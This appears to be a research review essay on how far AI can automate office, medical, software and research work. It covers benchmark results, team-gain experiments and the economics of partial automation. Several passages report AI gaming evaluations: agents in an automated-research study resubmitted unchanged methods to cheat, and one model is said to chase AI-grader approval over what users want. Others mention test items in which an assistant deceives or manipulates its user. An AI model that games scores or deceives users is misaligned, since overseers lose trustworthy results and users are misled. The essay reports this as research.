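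With a steep curve, a model nearly always manages short tasks and nearly always fails at long ones. Each improvement then takes the model from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at tasks of a particular length, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. With a flat curve, each improvement raises success a little on tasks of every length, like a rising tide. Workers get more warning from a rising tide, but they can't escape it for long by moving to a different kind of text task.

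The slope also affects how fast progress looks. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task at which the best models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, at the fast end of METR's estimates. But on a flat curve, a small rise in success rates increases that length a lot. With METR's steeper slope, the same improvement in *a* would have doubled the length only about every 11 months. The change in success rates is a better guide to progress, and Mertens and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

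Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for the difference between the curves. METR's tests include tasks that take seconds, but leaving out the shortest only reduces the slope of METR's curve to 0.99. Errors in workers' estimates of how long tasks take could flatten the MIT curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more. METR mostly used software and research problems with definite answers, such as finding a subtle bug, while the MIT study included tasks such as writing a memo, where many different versions would satisfy a manager.

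How the MIT team set the tasks probably contributes too. The prompt contained all the information the model needed and asked for at most 700 words. The computing tasks took people 20 hours on average, and much of that time presumably went on finding information and trying things out. A model that gets the information in the prompt skips many steps where it could go wrong, so a long task becomes more like a short one.

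### Freelance projects

AI gets much less help in the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built this test from real projects that freelancers had completed for pay. *Remote Labor Index*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. The projects involved over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. Human evaluators then decide whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's.

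| Results published | AI system | Share of projects done as well as the professional |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Early reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1 percent. That figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to the Chinese press report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's launch comparisons, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

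Better models account for only part of the rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The second agent helped because agents tend to overrate their own work.

Many failed projects look good at first. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone. Fable 5 produced a much better design than earlier models had, but its prongs were so crude that a jeweller would reject them. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. The Center for AI Safety says that agents are still weakest at operating professional software, which many of these projects require. That weakness is shrinking.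 OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and takes about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took 75 minutes.

On these projects too, models did no worse when the work took people longer. Current models can do some digital art and coding work in minutes when a person would need hours, but they fail at transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. Two very different tests therefore suggest that the time a task takes people is a poor guide to which office tasks AI will take over next, even if it is a good guide for software.

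AI was also a poor judge of this work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI grader and tuned it to accept about as many of the older models' projects as people did. The grader then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 percent. To notice the fake bathroom picture, the grader would have had to open the 3D file and inspect it, which takes the same skill the agents lack. A firm that uses AI to check AI's work may face the same problem.

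Price also affects how fast AI takes over whole projects. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5. If every attempt had used the full amount, each accepted project would have cost about $950, including the failed attempts, while clients paid about $600 on average. Actual spending was lower, since most attempts were meant to finish within the cap. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same cap would limit the cost to about $360 per accepted project. Neither figure includes the time people spend checking which projects are acceptable.

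### How the choice of tasks changes the ranking

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval compares AI's work with deliverables made by people in 44 US occupations, and it covers more ordinary office work than the freelance projects do. Grading by human experts is the standard. OpenAI also built an automated grader, but it agrees with the experts about 5 percentage points less often than they agree with each other.

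The newest models rank differently on different tests. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Fable 5.2 scored almost twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, but Opus 5.5 remains ahead on GDPval-AA, a variant of GDPval. Mowshowitz sees the Remote Labor Index result as proof that Fable 5.2 can do tasks that were previously impossible for AI, but he expects it to be hardly better than Opus 5.5 for everyday purposes. A new model can therefore expand what AI can do without changing everyday office work much.

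GPT-6.2 Astra leads on GDPx, which has 206 tasks in eleven fields such as chip design, finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET's categories. It argues that a test of the best models should concentrate on work valuable enough to justify their price, so GDPx leaves out industries such as government and real estate. That makes sense for tracking the best models, but GDPval's choice is better for predicting what happens to most office workers, because most of them don't do specialised work such as chip design.

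### From most of a task to all of it

AI can do most of a task well and still fail to finish it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six leading models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements for an employee's work, but none of the models' work was good enough to use without changes. For example, when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 put so much information into a chart that it was hard to read. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that both newer models also fell short of the employee standard.

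A score of 65 percent can be far from a finished task because the chances of meeting each requirement multiply, as task qualities do in the O-ring model. If AI has an independent 65 percent chance of meeting each of ten requirements, its chance of meeting all ten is about 1.3 percent.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
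| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

An employer who wants finished work gains little from the first 15-point improvement but a great deal from an improvement from 90 to 99 percent. If the freelance projects had ten such requirements each, the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent would mean that AI's success rate on each requirement rose from 69 to 92 percent. The true pattern is less extreme because failures in real work tend to occur together, as when a model misunderstands the brief and gets several things wrong. Even so, steady progress on the parts of a task can suddenly change who does the whole task. The MIT ratings may show less of this effect because they cover tasks that need only a short piece of text, with few steps that depend on each other.

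Epoch now partly automates one of its tasks, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one at the first attempt. Hong and colleagues then removed the task from the test. That makes sense if the aim is to find out what AI still can't do, but it means the 65 percent average leaves out work that AI already does well.

### When the last part costs more than it saves

A firm can let AI handle most of the work before it can finish every case, and pay people for the rest. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this arrangement is often the cheapest in the long run because each gain in AI's accuracy costs more than the one before. More data, larger models and more computing power improve accuracy predictably, but at some point another gain costs more than the labour it saves.

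Suppose a firm pays staff $100,000 a year to inspect photographs of its products. The annual cost of an AI system is $4,000 divided by the share of the work it leaves to people, so a system that leaves them 20 percent costs $20,000 and one that leaves them 10 percent costs $40,000.

| Share of the work AI does | Cost of the system | Net saving if one firm pays | Net saving per firm if 100 firms share the cost |
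|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $20,000 | $60,000 | $79,800 |
| 90% | $40,000 | $50,000 | $89,600 |
| 95% | $80,000 | $15,000 | $94,200 |
| 98% | $200,000 | –$102,000 | $96,000 |
| 99% | $400,000 | –$301,000 | $95,000 |

A firm that pays for the whole system itself does best by automating 80 percent of the task. Going from 80 to 90 percent would save another $10,000 in wages but cost another $20,000. If a hundred firms split the cost of one system, each does best by automating 98 percent, which leaves people 2 percent of the task instead of 20 percent. A hundredfold fall in the cost of AI would have the same effect.

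Li and colleagues estimated such costs for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They identified 420 visual tasks in 263 US occupations, asked 3,778 experts how accurate the work had to be, and measured how much accuracy improved as they trained models further. For firms that build their own systems, it would pay to automate work that accounts for about 11 percent of the wages for these tasks. Most of that saving comes from partial automation. People keep more of the work in complex tasks with many parts than in simple ones. When many firms share a system, the share worth automating rises sharply, and AI does the large majority of each task it is used for.

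This last result weakens the claim that partial automation will last, at least for jobs. Most firms use language models as a shared service, so their situation is closer to the last column of the table than to the one before it. People may well keep part of a task for good because automating all of it costs too much, but that part could be only 2 percent. Li and colleagues expect their reasoning to apply to language models, which also have diminishing returns, but the 11 percent figure doesn't apply to them.

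The example also assumes that the system can identify which photographs need a person's attention. If it can't, someone has to look at all of them, and much of the saving disappears. In the case of the fake bathroom picture, GPT-5.5 gave no sign that the project needed attention. Partial automation works only if AI is good at detecting its own failures, which a success rate doesn't measure.

### Work the tests leave out

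All these tests start after somebody has decided what the task is. Scale AI chose freelance projects because they are self-contained and have a clear brief, price and deliverable. In the MIT test, people wrote the task and supplied the facts. Employees often have to do this earlier work themselves, such as noticing that sales figures look wrong before anyone asks for an analysis, then finding out who has the data. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out repeated exchanges with other people and most work with files and software.

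The Remote Labor Index also leaves out dealing with clients, so its results may overstate or understate how well AI would do on real projects. Clients can make a project harder by changing the brief halfway through, but they also give feedback. An agent told that the prongs on a ring look crude would have a chance to fix them, whereas the index counts the first delivery as a failure.

The tests also give every failure the same weight, and a manager in the MIT test loses nothing by accepting a bad contract clause. Employers care how much each mistake costs, so the same success rate can be good enough for an internal memo and far too low for a contract. Suppose a person drafts a contract clause for $120 and makes a serious mistake 1 percent of the time, while AI drafts it for $6 and makes one 5 percent of the time. If a mistake costs $1,000, AI is cheaper, at $56 against $130 including the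 expected cost of mistakes. If a mistake costs $10,000, the person is cheaper, at $220 against $506. The two cost the same when a mistake costs $2,850.

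## Whether a person improves on what AI produces alone

An employer who can't rely on AI to finish a task can have a person work with it. Their combined results can be compared with those of the person alone, AI alone, or the better of the two. Only the last comparison measures the team gain. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a task in which people were right 55 percent of the time, AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Working with AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the team was still 4 points less accurate than AI alone.

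The right comparison depends on what the employer would otherwise do. If the law requires a person to decide, those 14 points are a good reason to buy the AI system. If AI could do the task alone, the employer would be paying people to make the results worse. Most experiments can't show which situation an employer is in, because they don't test AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues include that test.

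### The first experiments with office work

In 2023, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let some of them use ChatGPT. Those who could use it finished in 17 minutes instead of 27, and their grades were 18 percent higher.

The professionals added little to what ChatGPT wrote. A third of those with access said they submitted its first answer unchanged. Another 53 percent said they edited it, but they worked for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in, mostly on details such as filling in a placeholder. People who spent longer editing didn't get higher grades, and ChatGPT's raw output scored as well as the work people submitted with its help. People using ChatGPT therefore did much better than people working alone, but no better than ChatGPT alone. Editing may matter more in real jobs. Two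 weeks later, participants who used ChatGPT at work rated it slightly less useful than they had in the experiment, probably because their real tasks were longer and more complex.

Dell'Acqua and co-authors' 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group showed that AI can make people's work worse. Consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and better on tasks within the model's competence. On a business problem chosen to be beyond the model, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without GPT-4. Current models are much stronger and can solve some problems that were beyond AI in 2023, but consultants still have to recognise the problems that AI can't solve.

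### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's first meta-analysis, from 2024, combined 370 results from 106 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI that don't generate text. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, teams on average did worse than their better member when making decisions and better when creating something. Teams also tended to beat both members when the person was stronger, and to do worse than AI alone when the AI was stronger.

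The 2026 meta-analysis covers only generative AI and almost entirely different experiments, yet its averages are similar. People working with AI scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI alone, so the average loss remained even with much better technology. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that AI improved people's results most where it was better than they were. This was mainly in decision tasks, since people and AI were about equally good at creation tasks. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.

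These patterns are only suggestive, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the others in other ways. The average loss is a poor guide to any one task, because the 54 experiments behind it had very different results. Without eight outliers, it shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because it uses the higher of the person's and the AI's solo scores, which will sometimes be higher by luck. Since the meta-analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, most of the experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026.

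### How much people could add

To improve on AI, people have to be right in some cases where AI is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how often that happens. They gave 1,886 questions to GPT-5-mini and to about 420 online workers. The questions tested knowledge, factual accuracy, understanding of long documents, and the ability to spot an AI assistant deceiving its user. In the main test, the people didn't see the model's answers. A rule then chose between the model's answer and the people's majority answer, depending on how confident each was.

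People were right 49.9 percent of the time, AI alone 68.9 percent, and the best combination of the two 69.3 percent. The combination's gain over AI alone is about four of the 952 questions in the final test, and the study was far too small to distinguish that from chance.

People were right where AI was wrong on 8.9 percent of questions. If that is a share of all the questions, a perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would have scored about 68.9 + 8.9 = 77.8 percent. The other combinations follow from the same figures:

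| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 41.0% | 27.9% |
| AI wrong | 8.9% | 22.2% |

A firm that sent questions to people at random would therefore lose about three right answers for each one it gained. It needs some sign of which questions people will answer better than the AI. Xu and colleagues used the model's confidence to choose them, but their rules kept the AI's answer on 93 to 99 percent of questions and achieved less than a twentieth of the possible improvement.

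Confidence failed partly because it was often about as high when the model was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Even a good measure of the model's uncertainty would have had limited use, because questions that are hard for AI tend to be hard for people too. On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident, it scored 37.7 percent and the majority answer from people scored 35.2 percent. Sending all of these questions to people would not have raised the score, although always choosing the better of the two answers would have scored 53.3 percent. A useful rule has to find questions that are hard for AI but easy for people.

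The type of question may be a better guide. In one test of factual accuracy, the twelve questions that people got right and AI got wrong all needed only a single fact that a search could find. AI did better when a question required several facts in sequence. In one of the deception tests, people noticed when an assistant manipulated its user into revealing a researcher's email address, while AI noticed suspicious links. Xu and colleagues found these differences after the tests and in only a small number of questions, so nobody knows how well a rule based on them would work.

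The ceiling of 77.8 percent also depends on who takes part and which model they use. Specialists would probably correct more of the AI's errors than online workers did. A stronger model than GPT-5-mini would make fewer errors for people to correct.

### Too much trust and too little

People who see AI's advice before they decide can over-rely on it, by accepting wrong advice, or under-rely on it, by rejecting right advice. Xu and colleagues found both when they showed people a model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's 37.7. People adopted a suggestion 77 percent of the time when the model was right, but also 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. About two-thirds of the extra right answers came on questions the model had answered correctly, and the smaller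 improvement on the other questions could be due to chance.

The effort of checking suggestions seems to explain much of this. A suggestion helped when it pointed people to the relevant part of a long text, where they could quickly confirm it. It did harm when a question was tedious to work through, because people accepted the suggestion to avoid the work. Some also stuck with the first suggestion when the second was right.

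Radiologists tended to trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The standard for accuracy was the combined opinion of five senior specialists. The AI system, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Its predictions still didn't improve their average accuracy, although the clinical history did. The predictions helped when the system was confident and did harm when it was uncertain.

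Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors in how radiologists combined the evidence. The first was automation neglect, which means the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own view. That error alone would have lost some of the benefit without doing any harm. The second error caused the harm: radiologists treated the prediction as evidence independent of their own reading, though both were based on the same X-ray.

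Suppose 10 percent of patients have pneumonia, and a certain shadow is four times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't. Seeing the shadow raises the odds of pneumonia from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31 percent. If the AI reacts to the same shadow and the radiologist counts its warning as new evidence, the odds rise again to 16:9, or 64 percent. The radiologist, who had correctly thought pneumonia unlikely, now thinks it likely, even though the warning added no new information about the patient.

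*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment, also found that people give AI advice too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most X-rays should go either to a radiologist without AI or to AI alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more should go to a radiologist with AI, so training could change who should read them.

How radiologists use AI may also change with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. At first, the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the cases the AI flagged. By the second year, they rejected 12 percent. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have started checking less carefully. Either could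 lower the rejection rate, so the rate alone can't show which happened. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged cases and others almost none, so the quality of the team's work depended heavily on which radiologist was working with the AI.

### Diagnosis and cancer screening

In a trial in late 2023, GPT-4 alone scored higher on diagnosis than physicians using it, even though a doctor can ask a chatbot, unlike an image classifier, to explain its answers. The trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave 50 physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. The score covered their reasoning and proposed next steps as well as the final diagnosis. The median was 76 percent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored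 92 percent.

Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting explains part of the gap. The researchers had carefully refined the prompt for GPT-4's solo runs, while more than half of the physicians had never used such tools or used them less than once a month. Physicians may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

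The result for GPT-4 alone is less impressive because it came from only six cases, and clinicians had already examined the patients and summarised the relevant facts. Physicians do sometimes benefit from using GPT-4. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it on questions about managing a patient's care, which often have no single right answer.

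The strongest medical evidence comes from a Swedish breast cancer screening trial in which AI did part of the work instead of only giving advice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, AI assigned each scan to one radiologist or two and helped them detect cancers. Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. According to ecancer, earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

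Based on the published rates, screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it. But in the two years after screening, doctors found only about 11 fewer cancers in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the 80 or so extra cancers may therefore have been slow-growing ones that would have caused no symptoms in that time. Women in the AI group did have fewer large and aggressive cancers between screenings, though the trial wasn't designed to test that difference.

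This is a gain over people alone, and it took less human time. The trial doesn't show whether people and AI together do better than AI alone, because no woman had her scan read by AI alone. The screening took place in 2021 and 2022, so the trial also can't show whether a radiologist would improve on the best systems of 2026.

### Software developers

For software, the best-known experiments measure time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers do 246 tasks in early 2025 on projects they had worked on for five years on average. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut the time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

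The developers knew these projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and correcting its output. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't apply to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may save a lot of time.

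The main comparison was between developers using AI and developers working alone. In early tests, agents working without a developer often got the core of a change right but left out documentation or tests that the project required. On these projects in early 2025, a developer working alone was therefore probably a better option than an agent alone or a developer using AI.

METR (2026) ran a follow-up starting in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18 percent for the ten developers returning from the first study and by 4 percent for the new ones, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that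 AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

An experiment can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers withhold even a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 4 percent of the time on eight of them and 80 percent on the other two. If the developer submits only the eight, the experiment will show a saving of 4 percent, although the saving across all ten is about 19 percent.

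METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier but says its data are only weak evidence of how much. Developers' own estimates are not a reliable substitute, since developers in the first study were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower. Time saved is also an incomplete measure because people take on different work when they have AI. METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI as well as how much faster they worked. For instance, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display that would not have been worth making by hand.

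As agents do more of the programming, the more important question is whether a developer with an agent does better than the agent alone. Neither experiment was designed to test this.

### When a team gain appears

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) relates team gains to how often the person and the AI make the same errors and how well they can tell when they are right. Suppose AI is right 90 percent of the time and a person 80 percent. If the person is wrong wherever AI is wrong, the person can't correct any of its errors. If their errors are unrelated, at least one of them is right 98 percent of the time. The team could then score up to 8 points higher than AI alone, provided it can tell whose answer to use.

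In many office jobs, the person reviews the AI's answer and either keeps or changes it. Let *a* be the share of answers that AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The team's accuracy is

*a* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*.

This is higher than the AI's accuracy when the person corrects more answers than they spoil, that is, when (1 − *a*) × *c* is greater than *a* × *f*. The table assumes 1,000 answers and a reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors.

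| AI's accuracy alone | Errors the person corrects | Share of right answers the person can spoil before the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 | 21% |
| 90% | 50 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 5 | 0.5% |

As AI improves, a reviewer whose changes once helped can start to make its output worse, even if the reviewer is as skilled as before. This fits the 2024 finding that a person and AI working together tend to do better than either alone when the person is stronger, and worse than AI alone when AI is stronger.

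The review also has to be worth its cost. At 99 percent accuracy, 1,000 answers contain ten errors, and a reviewer who catches half of them and introduces none corrects five. If each error would cost the firm $10,000, the review is worth up to $50 per answer. At $1,000 per error, it is worth up to $5, which pays for only a few minutes of a professional's time.

Dividing the work can avoid some of these problems. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the study of 227 radiologists, and the physician Eric Topol argue for giving AI and radiologists separate roles (Radiological Society of North America, 2025). *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* (Radiology Business) describes one version, in which AI reads some scans, radiologists read others, and the two read the rest together. Radiologists then can't rely too much or too little on AI for the scans they read alone.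 But someone still has to decide which scans go to AI, to radiologists or to both, and the experiment with GPT-5-mini shows how badly that can work when the decision depends on a model's confidence.

Dividing a task can also leave out the question that matters. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break difficult questions into smaller ones, send those it was unsure about to people, and combine the answers. On 20 questions that required looking up facts, this method scored 55 percent, compared with 45 for people alone and 30 for AI alone. It got all of the deception questions wrong. In one of them, an assistant discussing gardening was secretly trying to get its user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. People might have noticed the deception if they had seen the whole conversation,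 which would fit the view that some tasks are hard to separate.

A person and AI can also reach an answer together that neither would have found alone, so the ceiling of 77.8 percent no longer applies in those cases. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also did better with its help than without it on questions GPT-4o couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its right answers. GPT-4o may have helped by explaining a concept or clarifying the question.

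GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points on average compared with working alone, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, raised them by 16. But a better model also scores higher by itself, so the amount a person adds to the AI's own score can shrink even as the AI helps people more.

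## Whether judgement stays a human task

A person reviewing AI's work can improve it only if they know which answers to change, and people usually call that ability judgement. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use the word more narrowly, for deciding how much each outcome is worth, and keep it separate from prediction. Real jobs mix the two. A consultant has to choose which of the client's problems to study, rank the possible solutions, decide how much extra cost a safer solution is worth, and tell when the report is good enough to send. AI may do some of these tasks well and others badly.

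Most of the evidence is about judgement in research work, especially AI research, because people can often score those choices afterwards. A manager who turns down a merger, by contrast, rarely learns how it would have gone.

### Ranking options by expert opinion

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI ranks research proposals as experienced researchers do. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

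The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would manage 77 percent. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. None of the other models was clearly better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of agents.

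Part of the gap arose because models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its question, although their instructions told them not to. One such question was how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. An employer's AI system could make the same mistake by approving a plan because it matches a poor request.

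### Judgement or convention

Agreeing with experts shows good judgement only if the experts are right, and nobody carried out the proposals to find out. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on only 53 percent of pairs, so one expert's preference on an ordinary pair barely predicted another's. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement rose to 68 percent only when researchers were strongly confident in their preferences, and it rose further when a large gap in scores was also required. The human score of 77 percent therefore applies to unusually clear cases.

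Baig and colleagues checked the remaining agreement against people who had been in a different discussion, so it doesn't come only from researchers persuading each other. It could still reflect conventions that the whole group shared, since all ten researchers came from two organisations in the same field. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

The transcripts show why the researchers disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, one had misread the proposal. In 23 percent, they disagreed about facts that an experiment could settle, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21 percent, they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Choosing those weights is judgement in the narrow sense, and a model trained to match the average expert would learn only what experts in the field usually prefer.

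Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring choices against outcomes. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) does this for choices partway through a long task, where an agent has several options and the record shows which one worked out better. A model trained to make these choices improved on tasks it hadn't seen, and its advice raised another agent's success rate from 14.6 to 33.7 percent. At least some of what people call judgement is therefore a skill AI can learn from examples, as Frey and Osborne's account of machine learning would suggest.

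### When AI can test every option

AI does much better when it can try its ideas and see the scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false beliefs). Each agent studied earlier research and its team's results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It repeated this for up to 48 hours.

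For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues warn that this isn't a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a score and couldn't improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods for each fault. If only 2 percent of an agent's ideas are better than the best human one, the chance that at least one of 150 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95 percent. An agent can therefore outperform the researchers by testing all its ideas, even if it can't tell which are good.

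Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The human figure seems to be an average over all six ideas people proposed for reducing deception, and the best one closed more than half of the gap.

A better test of human judgement was a further 30 runs in which the agents started from a researcher's idea. These agents did no better than those that chose their own direction, so people added nothing by picking the starting point, at least for agents that had already read the published research.

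Firms can test some of their choices in the same way. An online shop can show 150 headlines to different customers and keep the one that sells the most, so it hardly needs an editor with a good eye for headlines. A firm can't try out many mergers before choosing one, so that decision still depends on judgement.

### Setting trade-offs

Chen's agents didn't have to decide what counted as a better model, because the researchers had already decided. They had chosen the faults and the benchmarks, and they disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also chose to combine the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* results and takes the *n*th root. That choice can change which method wins, as in this example with two benchmarks:

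| | Gap closed on benchmark 1 | Gap closed on benchmark 2 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Method B | 45% | 40% | 42.5% | 42.4% |

Method A scores higher on the ordinary average, but method B scores higher on the geometric mean, which penalises a method that barely improves results on one kind of test. More testing can't show which average is right, because that depends on how bad it would be to leave that weakness in place.

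People set the trade-off, but this took little of their time. They set it once, and it then applied to all 1,601 methods the agents proposed, as with the bank's cost for a wrongly blocked payment. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the results.

Someone also has to notice when AI raises a score in a way nobody wanted. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of the methods, and in most of these cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, though Mowshowitz reports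 that most feedback on the model has been negative.

AI may still be able to decide trade-offs. Researchers have hardly tested this, partly because they have no agreed answers to score a model against. When experts weigh novelty against feasibility differently, a model that agrees with one expert will disagree with another.

### Choosing the problem

Somebody has to choose what to work on before anyone can rank methods. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests how well agents make this choice by giving them the research published in a field up to 2025 and asking them to propose new projects. It then compares their proposals with the papers researchers published in that field in 2026. Across four fields and more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of matching what people went on to do. They were better at finding the directions a field would take than at turning those directions into concrete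 approaches.

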